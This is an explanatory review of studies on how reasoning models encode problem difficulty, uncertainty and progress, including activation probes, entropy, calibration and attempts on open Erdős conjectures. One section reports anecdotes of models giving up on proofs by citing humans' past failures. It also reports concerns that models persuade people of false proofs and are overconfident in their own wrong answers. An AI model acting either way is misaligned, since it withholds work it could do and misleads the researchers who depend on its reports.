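# How reasoning models represent problem difficulty and uncertainty about open problems

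## What difficulty, uncertainty and an open problem mean for a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended working, called a trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the method well known, and by 2026 reasoning models were proving research conjectures that had stood for decades. Their traces include many remarks that read like judgements of the task, such as that a problem looks hard, that the last step may be wrong, or that nobody has ever solved this problem. Researchers measure these remarks and also the numbers a model computes while it writes, which carry similar information. A reliable way to predict failure would save computing costs and keep wrong answers out of use, but trusting a poor predictor could lead someone to drop a problem that the model was able to solve.

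Much of the confusion about difficulty and uncertainty in reasoning models arises because "hard", "unsure" and "open" each refer to several things, and researchers can easily measure one and report another.

### How a trace comes about

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A trace of 20,000 tokens takes 20,000 rounds. The model ends the trace with a marker and then writes the answer. Because the draw is usually random, the same prompt can lead to a different trace and answer on each run.

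A reasoning model's trace may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Thinking?* that developers typically reward a model in training for a correct final answer and don't directly reward or penalize the tokens before it. Models get more answers right when they write out their working first, but the reason is less settled.

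A sign of difficulty can turn up in the activations, in the next-token probabilities or in the written words.

Activations, also called hidden states, are the lists of numbers, typically thousands of entries long, that a model computes at each layer for each token. Activations at the last token of the prompt exist before the model has written a word, so any information they carry about difficulty comes from the problem's text alone. Activations halfway through a trace also reflect how the attempt has gone so far. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) treats these as separate quantities, and its results support the distinction. Reasoning models differed from ordinary ones in how difficulty related to the path of the activations during writing, but they had no matching advantage at the end of the prompt. To estimate a property such as difficulty from activations,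 researchers fit a probe, which is a simple and usually linear predictor.

The next-token probabilities give a more direct number, token entropy, which is how spread out the probabilities are at one position:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token in the vocabulary, and the sum runs over all tokens. With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens gives 0.693, and a distribution with 99.9% on one token and the rest on another gives just under 0.01. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed this for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model had practically one continuation. Only 20% exceeded 0.672, which means the choice was roughly as open as a coin toss,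 or more so. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" were among the tokens with the highest average entropy, while word endings and fragments of code were among those with the lowest.

High entropy sometimes reflects doubt only about wording, rather than about the mathematics. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where "company" and "company's" are both likely. The entropy there is high, but the choice between them doesn't affect the reasoning.

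Expressed doubt consists of phrases in the trace such as "not sure" or "let me reconsider". It is the easiest signal to access, since anyone with the trace can search for these phrases. The model samples them, like every other token, from a distribution shaped by training, so it may write "wait" more out of habit than because of any measurable uncertainty. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

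### Four questions that sound alike

Suppose someone hands a model a mathematics problem. People often run together four questions about that pairing:

- How hard is the problem? That depends on the yardstick, and on whose results went into it.
- How likely is this model to solve it? That depends on the model and its settings, including how many attempts it gets and how long it may write.
- How sure is the model of the answer it currently has? There has to be an answer first.
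- Is the problem known to be unsolved? That is a fact about the literature on a given date.

Difficulty, uncertainty and open status often don't coincide. Multiplying two forty-digit numbers is tedious but easy by most human standards, yet a small model without a calculator may get it wrong on every run and state the wrong product without expressing any doubt. A model may also need only one try to solve a problem that is listed as unsolved.

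Experiments need careful design to separate a model's chance of success from its confidence in a finished answer. To measure confidence before an attempt, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for a probability of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. They had to set the reasoning budget to zero for reasoning models, because a model that can write a trace can solve the whole task there and then report its confidence in that solution. Every model they tested, up to those of late 2025, overestimated its success rate, but most still generally gave higher probabilities to the tasks they could do.

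Those two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of accuracy. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual success rate. A well-calibrated model should solve about eighty of every hundred problems to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, here a success above a failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model that assigns 0.7 to every problem and solves 70% of them has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence is useless for choosing among problems. A model that assigns 0.99 to every problem it solves and 0.98 to every problem it fails has an AUROC of 1, but it is very poorly calibrated if it fails half the time.

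Someone with a fixed budget and a long list of problems needs good ranking, while someone deciding whether a single attempt is worth $300 needs a calibrated probability of success.

Calibration has more than one measure. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the calibration gap, which is the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, from expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and summarizes the mismatch across the bins. If a model gives 0.9 confidence to the half of its answers that are wrong and 0.1 to the half that are right, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5. The calibration gap is therefore zero, even though the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Expected calibration error reveals the problem, as does AUROC, which is 0.

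### Measures of difficulty

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) write in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, "Difficulty is subjective: it depends on the actor facing the task". Researchers measure difficulty by human ratings, a model's failure rate, or the length of its reasoning trace.

Human ratings mostly come from item response theory, a method from educational testing. It uses the record of who solved what to estimate each problem's difficulty and each person's ability, much as chess ratings are estimated from game results. A problem that strong students miss gets a high difficulty score. The usual dataset, part of a collection called Easy2Hard-Bench, has about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, with difficulties from 0 to 1 based on the results of secondary school students. The collection also includes scores for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but Lugoloobi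 and Russell (2025) explain in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* that those scores come from applying the same method to the results of language models, so they are not human ratings.

To estimate a model's failure rate on a problem, researchers run the model several times and count the wrong answers. If it answers correctly in 3 of 8 attempts, the estimated success rate is 3/8 = 0.375 and the estimated failure rate is 5/8 = 0.625. With only eight attempts the estimate is imprecise, and an exact 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.24 to 0.91. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues used 50 attempts per problem for their smaller models but only 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, because of the cost. With 5 attempts, the estimate can take only six values.

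Whether a problem counts as difficult for a model also depends on how success is defined. If one correct attempt is enough, the model in the example has solved the problem. If only the most frequent answer is scored, the result depends on the five wrong attempts. If those all give different answers, the correct answer wins with three votes. If they all give the same wrong number, the model fails, although the same runs would count as a success under the first rule.

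Now put the two measures next to each other. The figures in this table are invented:

| Problem | Human rating (0 easiest, 1 hardest) | Correct attempts out of 8 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 3 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.55 | 6 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.80 | 7 | 0.125 |

Students find C the hardest and A the easiest, but for this model the order is exactly reversed. That could happen if A needs careful counting of many cases and C needs a theorem that few students know but that appears often in the model's training data. The two orders are not so neatly reversed in real data, but they agree less as models improve. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, the rank correlation between human ratings and the model's own difficulty, as estimated by a probe on its activations, fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. A probe trained on human ratings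 is therefore not interchangeable with one trained on the model's own difficulty, even if papers call both results "difficulty".

Trace length is the easiest measure to obtain, since it needs no answer key and no students, but the evidence for it is mixed. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* found that, in four reasoning domains, the length of a model's trace predicts how long people take on the same items. The Decoder describes tests of ten reasoning models, most of which wrote more on harder tasks. But when the researchers combined two questions into one, which should take about as much effort as the two questions separately, none of the models matched that total.

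There are other reasons to be cautious about using trace length to measure difficulty. Palod and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on the step-by-step records of a search algorithm solving mazes, so they could measure difficulty exactly by counting the operations the algorithm needs. On mazes from the same generator as the training data, the model's traces were longer where the algorithm's were. On some other kinds of maze, this relation disappeared. On 100 empty grids, about the easiest pathfinding task there is, the model produced 5 valid plans, and on some grids it kept writing up to its limit of 32,000 tokens. The model had about 380 million parameters and had learned to imitate one algorithm, so the result may not carry over to large commercial systems, but it does show that length can follow familiarity instead of difficulty. Further training can also weaken the link between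 length and difficulty. On *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark in which models match maps to street photographs, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces for harder items, while small Qwen models with extra training on the task wrote traces of nearly constant length and got more items right than before.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that humans rated as difficult, including ones well within its ability. They conclude that length reflects human difficulty and not the model's own risk of failure. The claim about risk of failure seems too strong, because in the same data length fell as the success rate rose, which is what we would expect if length were a rough guide to failure.

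### Why an open problem has no difficulty label

An open problem is a question with no known solution at the time the model gets it. Most or all of the measures above are hard to apply to such a question. No student has solved it, so item response theory lacks the data needed to estimate its difficulty. Measuring a failure rate requires a way to grade attempts, and there is no answer key. One can still count the tokens in the trace, but nobody can check what the count indicates about difficulty.

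Formal proof makes it possible to grade a model's attempts at problems whose answers nobody knows. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, states 68 conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The conjectures come from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and all were open as of August 2026. In a series of runs with varying budgets, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of them and resolved none, so all 56 have an observed failure rate of 1. These rates cannot rank the conjectures by difficulty, though some may be one good idea away from a proof and others may be out of reach for a century. With two to five attempts on each conjecture, the results also do not show that the model's chance of success is small. If the chance were one in three, three attempts would all fail about 30%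 of the time.

The success rates for the five conjectures that the model resolved are more surprising. Bloom had chosen the list from 652 open problems as the most interesting and apparently difficult. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the five, about colouring infinite graphs, in all six attempts, and proved another, about the prime factors of sums, in all four. Nobody could have known before the first run that the model would resolve these two so reliably, and the authors warn that other problems on the list may yet have surprisingly simple solutions.

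A problem labelled "open" may simply be one for which nobody has found a published solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how the label was used on Bloom's website of Erdős problems, where 685 of 1,105 entries were open in October 2025. It meant, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) reports running Gemini on 700 of the site's open conjectures and settling the status of 13, of which 8 already had solutions in the literature. It concludes that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". Other lists have a stricter standard. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of problems that have "resisted serious attempts", which is some evidence of difficulty, at least for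 the people who tried. Under either standard, the label needs a date. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) reports that a review of its collection led to one problem being dropped because its answer was already in print and four others being moved because they had been resolved in 2026.

### Hints and reputations

The mathematician W. T. Gowers sketches a notion of difficulty that may suit research problems better. It appears in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, which comments on an OpenAI model's counterexample to a famous conjecture of Erdős. Gowers calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Gowers replaces the program with hints, so the difficulty of a proof is the length of the shortest sequence of bits that would let an expert reconstruct it.

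Length alone will not do, because an expert without the hint can simply try every possible one. There are 2ᵏ sequences of k bits. So Gowers suggests a cost of about

2ᵏ + t

where k is the length of the hint and t is the time the expert then needs to finish the proof. A proof that needs a 5-bit hint costs 32 trials plus the finishing time. At 20 bits it is more than a million trials. A longer hint raises the first term and usually lowers the second, so the difficulty of the proof is the best available trade between them.

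In the unit distance case, the first hint would be "look for a counterexample", which is one bit if the alternative is "look for a proof". Gowers argues that it should count for more, since he and most others believed the conjecture. One way to measure the hint, though not one Gowers uses, is by the probability that experts gave to the idea beforehand. At 5%, it would be worth log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Gowers suspects that the whole hint sequence for this result would be fairly short, and a good deal shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, though he says he is speculating. The measure requires a proof, so it can't be applied to a problem that is still open. But it can help explain how a problem with a solution of modest complexity can go unsolved for decades, because nobody with the right knowledge happened to try the right few hints.

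Reputation can make that more likely. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, an article on the AI proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it is considered hard. The problem then stays unsolved, which confirms its reputation. This is plausible, but the recent run of short AI proofs supports it less than it seems to, because AI systems have mostly left problems without short proofs unsolved, and those failures don't make the news. Reputation can also misdirect effort without reducing it. Thomas Bloom writes in the same *Remarks* that most of the work on the unit distance problem probably went into trying to prove a false statement, because Erdős had always believed it.

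Reasoning models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about which problems are hopeless. If a model's activations or words mark a famous conjecture as very hard, that signal could come from something in the mathematics or from the conjecture's reputation, and researchers can't tell which from the signal alone.

### Giving up and claiming too much

A model can fail on an open problem by giving up on something it could have done. Scientific American reports that mathematicians have seen models try to avoid looking for a new proof by citing humans' failed attempts, though the evidence is so far anecdotal. The opposite error is to announce a false proof. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to the *Remarks*, notes that a celebrated success does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for a model to convince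 people it has a proof than to find a correct one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) adds to this concern with its finding that, on multiple-choice questions, models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when the answer came from the user, and up to 60% when it was their own.

A model can avoid false claims by declining every open problem, or avoid giving up by always claiming a proof, so the rate of either error means little without the other. A proof checker can reject a false proof in minutes, but a missed solution goes unnoticed until another attempt succeeds. For example, Adamczewski and Bloom's list includes the Erdős–Sós conjecture, that a graph with enough edges must contain every tree of a certain size. GPT-6 Astra failed on it in two of three attempts, and those two failures looked no different from the 172 on the conjectures that are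 still open.

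## Reading difficulty from a model's activations

Researchers fit a probe to a model's activations on problems of known difficulty, then test it on new problems. These probes predict human difficulty ratings very well. They are less accurate at predicting the model's own failures, and this accuracy drops further when the model reasons for longer.

### How to fit a difficulty probe

The first step is to choose a set of problems and a difficulty label for each. Any measure from the previous section can serve as the label, but the choice limits what the probe can show. Lugoloobi and Russell used ratings from exam results. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) used the logarithm of the number of tokens that Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, wrote on each of 497 competition problems.

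Difficulty labels based on failed attempts can be unreliable for the hardest problems. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) took problems that an open-weight model had failed in all six sampled attempts. They ran the model six more times on each problem, always choosing the most likely token and, in five of the runs, also slightly altering its activations. These runs solved between 10.3% and 22.9% of the problems, depending on the model and dataset. A measured failure rate of 1 may therefore just mean that ordinary sampling missed the solution.

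The second step is to run the model on each prompt and save its activations at the last token, before it writes anything. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the problem to mark the start of the model's turn, so the last token is always the same. Its activations still differ between problems because attention layers carry information forward from the earlier text. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, this gives 28 lists of 3,584 numbers per problem, one for each layer.

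Third comes the probe itself, which predicts difficulty as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the d activations, w₁ to w_d are the weights, b is a constant and ŷ is the predicted difficulty. The usual method, ridge regression, picks the weights that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where n is the number of training problems, yᵢ is the label of problem i, ŷᵢ is the prediction for it, and λ sets how heavily the method penalizes large weights. The penalty matters because there are often more weights than problems. With 3,584 weights and 400 training problems, a probe with no penalty can usually match any labels exactly, including random ones. If the label is just success or failure, researchers use logistic regression instead, which passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped function to get a probability.

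The fourth step is to choose the layer. Researchers who try every layer and report the best score can unintentionally overstate the probe's accuracy, because the best score is partly luck. Ishraq and colleagues give an example from a contest to predict whether a model's correct answers survive a rewording of the problem. The organizers' baseline probe had a reported accuracy of 58.4%. The average over layers was 50.1%, about the same as guessing, and when Ishraq and colleagues chose the layer without looking at the test problems, the accuracy was 55.2%. Lugoloobi and colleagues avoid this bias by setting aside 20% of the training problems to choose the layer, token position and penalty, then running the chosen probe once on a separate test set.

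The last step is to score the probe on the test problems. For graded labels, the score is often Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and is 1 if they agree fully, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Some papers instead report R², the share of the variation in difficulty that the probe predicts. R² values look lower, since an R² of 0.37 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.6. For success or failure labels, the score is usually AUROC.

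### Human ratings and ratings from other models

Lugoloobi and Russell ran this procedure on 60 open-weight models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The models included several generations of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, versions specialized for mathematics or code, and reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama on R1's traces. The problems came from three parts of Easy2Hard-Bench.

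| Problems | Whose results set the ratings | Best rank correlation | Model with the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics contests) | Students | 0.88 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Human contestants | 0.81 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Language models | 0.58 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |

These scores are slightly inflated because the same five-fold cross-validation was used to choose the best layer and position and to compute the score, but luck can explain little of a score as high as 0.88. The best probes mostly used middle layers. The last token was the best position for half of the models on Codeforces, but on the mathematics sets the best position was sometimes as many as 16 tokens from the end.

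Larger models gave slightly better probes. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap between each score and a perfect 1. On the AMC problems the exponent was 0.045, so a model with ten times as many parameters would have a gap about 10% smaller. The smallest models already scored 0.82 or more, though a half-billion-parameter model can presumably solve few of these contest problems. So a model's activations can contain information that predicts how hard a problem is for students, even when the model is far from able to solve it.

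Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other language models. Their comparison can't establish this, because the human and model ratings belong to different problems, and school word problems may be harder to rank. Later work by Lugoloobi and colleagues avoids this problem by using both kinds of label on the same AMC problems. Across two Qwen mathematics models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human ratings and only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

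Lugoloobi and Russell also fitted new probes after every step of reinforcement learning to see how well each kind of difficulty could be read as the model trained. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a version of GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Probes for the AMC ratings stayed as good or improved, mainly in the middle layers, while probes for the GSM8K ratings lost up to half of their score in early and middle layers. After they removed the overall trend over training, steps with a better AMC probe tended to have higher accuracy, while the relation for GSM8K was weakly negative.

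The GSM8K ratings came from other language models, so a model should be expected to diverge from them as it improves. The result also comes from a single training run, whose successive steps are not independent. It therefore does not establish that the model became worse at representing which problems it could solve.

In a separate experiment, again with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Lugoloobi and Russell used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. They took the direction from the AMC probe's weights. Pushing toward "easy" raised accuracy on MATH500 at every level of predicted difficulty, most clearly at the strongest setting. It also made answers shorter and more likely to include Python code. Pushing toward "hard" mostly lowered accuracy, although a small push helped on the hardest problems. In one case, the unsteered model repeated a fragment of a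 word until it reached its length limit, while the steered model wrote code and got the correct answer, 64. A model that fails like this might improve under any push that breaks the loop or prompts it to write code, so the gain is weak evidence that the model uses the direction to judge difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell tested steering only on this model and warn that the effect may be specific to it.

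### Predicting success before the model starts writing

The useful label for deciding whether to run a model on a problem is whether that model will solve it. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) showed that linear classifiers on activations at the question's last token can separate problems a reasoning model goes on to solve from those it fails. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how well this works at different levels of effort. They had GPT-OSS-20B answer each problem five times and counted the problem as solved if the most frequent answer was correct.

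| Reasoning effort | Share solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network | AUROC, words of the problem only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe's predictions get worse as the model improves. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that at high effort the information is still in the activations but no longer in a linear form, because a small neural network makes up most of the drop in performance. Their other results don't fit this explanation well. When the label was the success rate on AMC problems, the network's rank correlation at high effort was only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

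Part of the decline may have little to do with activations, because a predictor that used only the words of the problem also got worse at high effort, from 0.68 to 0.58. There were also very few failures to predict. The scores are averages over three test sets, and on one of them, AIME 2025, the model solved 93.3% of the 30 problems at high effort, leaving two failures. An AUROC based on two failures can vary widely by chance, and it counts for a third of the average if the three sets have equal weight.

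A more basic reason to expect a decline is that, if the reasoning in the trace helps determine the answer, the outcome is not settled when the prompt ends. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides some support for this from five small models without reasoning training. Probes on activations from before the models wrote out their reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for every model on questions about anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most. A probe at the end of the prompt should therefore be least informative on problems that need a long search, which probably include research problems.

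Even a mediocre probe can save money when the choice is between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted one probe per model and sent each problem to the model with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty in ridge regression.) Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap model has p = 0.8 and c = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.9 and c = 1. The values are 0.78 and 0.70, so the cheap model gets the problem. If its chance were only 0.5, its value would drop to 0.48 and the expensive model would get it. On the MATH dataset this rule matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less money. A mistake here costs little, since some model still attempts every problem. Using the same probe to decide that nobody should attempt a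 problem would be much riskier.

### Attention heads and first-token entropy

Most probe studies stop at the layer. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, tried to find out which parts of the layer the difficulty reading comes from. They fitted a probe to the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems with difficulty levels. They then looked at the layer's attention heads, the parallel units that each gather information from earlier tokens. For each head they set the output of all the others to zero and measured how far the remaining output pointed along the probe's direction. A head's score was

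Δ = (average reading on level 9 problems) − (average reading on level 3 problems)

Heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 had clearly positive scores, so they responded more to hard problems, and heads 10 to 13 responded more to easy ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has the same architecture and reasoning training, heads 10 to 13 responded more to hard problems instead. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no clear pattern apart from one head that responded to hard problems.

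To test the heads, Lee and colleagues multiplied the output of Qwen's "easy" heads by 0.1 and doubled that of its "hard" heads. The probe's average reading rose from 2.7 to 3.8 on level 3 problems and from 9.6 to 10.2 on level 9 problems. This test is close to circular, because they had chosen the heads for their effect on that same probe. They therefore ran a second test, with separate problems for fitting the probe, choosing the heads and measuring the effect. In Qwen, the change meant to lower the reading lowered it by 0.135, but changing random heads lowered it by 0.370. The change meant to raise the reading instead lowered it by 0.045. In the DeepSeek model, the readings shifted in the expected directions, by −0.653 and +0.379, but changing heads matched for size of activation produced a larger rise of 0.833. Lee and colleagues take the second test as confirmation. For Qwen it looks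 more like a failure to replicate, and the numbered heads are best treated as a description of one probe.

The effect on answer length was also inconsistent. Making level 3 problems look harder to Qwen shortened its answers from 809 to 692 tokens on average, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a tendency to give up early. The same kind of change made Llama's answers 267 tokens longer.

Their comparison with entropy is more useful. A simpler way to estimate difficulty is to compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, without a probe. Lee and colleagues compared both measures with the human difficulty levels. They also calculated partial correlations, which estimate how strongly two quantities are related once the influence of others is removed.

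| Model | Probe | First-token entropy | Probe, after removing entropy, prompt length and topic | Entropy, after removing the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.846 | 0.599 | 0.100 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.387 | 0.427 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.820 | 0.175 | 0.291 | −0.083 |

The probe is the better predictor in all three models. In the DeepSeek and Llama models, entropy adds almost no predictive value once the probe's reading is known, so the probe is measuring something other than uncertainty about the next token. In Qwen, the probe's score drops from 0.846 to 0.100 after adjusting for entropy, prompt length and topic, so most of what it captured overlaps with those factors. Entropy also keeps some predictive value of its own in Qwen. The last two columns are not directly comparable, since one adjusts for three factors and the other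 for one. First-token entropy is measured at only one position, and entropy over a whole trace may behave differently.

A probe that ranks problems well on one dataset may not work on another. When Lee and colleagues applied the DeepMath probes to MATH500 without refitting them, the correlation with its five difficulty levels was 0.467 for Qwen, 0.410 for Llama and 0.246 for the DeepSeek model. The average reading still rose from each level to the next in all three models. Having only five levels limits the correlation somewhat, but probes this weak would often put two individual problems in the wrong order.

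### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

Reasoning training could make difficulty easier to read from a model's activations, since a model that budgets its effort needs some estimate of how much each problem will take. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* is the most careful test of this idea. It compares six reasoning models with ordinary models of the same family and size. Two of the reasoning models share a partner, so there are eleven models in total. Every model attempted 500 programming problems from Codeforces, 500 mathematics problems and 500 logic puzzles about whether a set of conditions can all be true at once.

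The difficulty labels came from the results of 32 language models, using the simplest form of item response theory:

P(model j solves problem i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j and bᵢ is the difficulty of problem i, so a model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The resulting difficulty scale correlated only moderately with outside measures; its correlation with Codeforces ratings, for example, was 0.55. The study's difficulty scores therefore describe how hard problems are for language models as a group.

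The researchers recorded activations throughout the trace and treated them as points on a path. Directness is the straight-line distance from the first point to the last, divided by the length of the path between them. It ranges from 0 for a path that returns to its start to 1 for a straight path. Long paths tend to be less direct whatever they represent. In a random walk, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so directness is around 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Models write more on hard problems, so hard problems would tend to have less direct paths even if length were the only difference.

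To remove the effect of length, the researchers fitted a line predicting each problem's directness from the logarithm of the trace length, separately for every model and layer, and correlated the residuals with difficulty. In programming, this correction changed the median correlation for reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41, while the corrected value for ordinary models was close to zero. At a given length, then, harder programming problems were associated with more direct paths only in the reasoning models. The difference between reasoning and ordinary models was small in mathematics (+0.05 against −0.11) and nearly absent in the logic puzzles (+0.26 against +0.24).

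The sign of the result depends on the form of the correction. A correction based on the inverse square root of length gave almost the same ranking of models as the original. When the researchers compared traces within bands of similar length, the ranking by corrected directness was closer to the reverse of the original, with a correlation of −0.62. They report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming remained under all the corrections, though its size varied. The gap is probably real, but the figure of +0.41 deserves little weight.

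Linear probes at the end of the prompt read the difficulty of programming problems about equally well in reasoning and ordinary models, and which type did better varied from pair to pair. While the models were writing, difficulty was harder to read in the reasoning models. On the logic puzzles, the best R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.33 for reasoning models and from 0.36 to 0.50 for ordinary models.

The most likely explanation for the end-of-prompt results is that ordinary models already have the information about difficulty at that point. Lugoloobi and Russell's figures fit this. On AMC problems, reading difficulty from activations scored 0.847 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.842 for the DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size and family. If that explanation is right, reasoning training may change how a model uses the information without making it easier to read.

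The lower scores during writing need another explanation, and the study doesn't establish one. The information may take a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't detect. Lee and colleagues suggest that training on another model's traces compresses the differences between easy and hard problems, which would also explain the DeepSeek model's poor result on MATH500. The length correction, which removed trace length from both the activations and the difficulty labels before these probes were fitted, could also contribute. If length follows difficulty more closely in reasoning models, the correction removes more of the difficulty information from their activations.

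### Reading progress through a trace

A person watching a model work for an hour would also like to know how far along it is. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2026), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, defined progress after k tokens as

k / (k + r)

where r is the number of tokens still to come. A model that has written 4,000 tokens of a trace that will run to 16,000 is 25% done. They collected traces from three small reasoning models on about 25,000 mathematics questions, divided each trace into ten equal parts, and trained linear probes to tell from the activations at one token which part it came from. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. They trained only on traces of up to 16,000 tokens or so and kept the longer ones for a separate test.

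| Model | Accuracy, traces up to 16K tokens | Accuracy, longer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% |

Middle-layer probes usually made small errors on shorter traces, where the Qwen3-4B probe was off by 1.1 parts on average. On longer traces, the Qwen3-4B probe's error nearly doubled, and the DeepScaleR probe's accuracy was barely better than guessing.

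One would expect this fall if the probes rely partly on counting tokens. The 8,000th token is about halfway or further through every training example, but before or very close to the halfway point in all of the longer traces. A probe that has learned to associate that position with "at least half done" will be wrong on all of the longer traces.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested a rule that ignores activations and divides the current position by the average trace length for the dataset. On shorter DeepScaleR traces, the rule was off by 18.5 percentage points on average and the best probe by 15.7. On the 36 longer traces, the rule was off by 31.7 points and the best probe by 32.0. Activations therefore improved slightly on the token count for shorter traces, but not for the small sample of longer ones. The researchers caution that the probes may reflect position and expected length as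 much as any representation of the remaining work. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* raises a similar doubt about probes that predict success partway through a trace. Its 2026 analysis reached an AUROC of 0.873 on DeepSeek-R1's output using only the success rate of the other attempts at each problem.

Some of the error is unavoidable, because the remaining length is partly random. When the researchers restarted Qwen3-4B eight times from the same point in a trace, the implied progress differed from its average by 2.7 percentage points, compared with around 6 for the two smaller models. These differences are well below the probes' errors, so predictors could be more accurate.

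The definition has a more serious limitation for hard problems. It measures progress by how close the model is to the end of its trace, so a model about to give a wrong answer or give up counts as 99% done. The end of the trace mostly coincides with the solution on problems the model usually solves, but on problems it usually fails, a high progress reading doesn't indicate whether a solution is near.

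### The missing study of open problems

All of these studies used questions with known answers, drawn from contests, school exercises, generated puzzles or datasets. No published work appears to have fitted a difficulty probe to the activations of a model working on an open problem.

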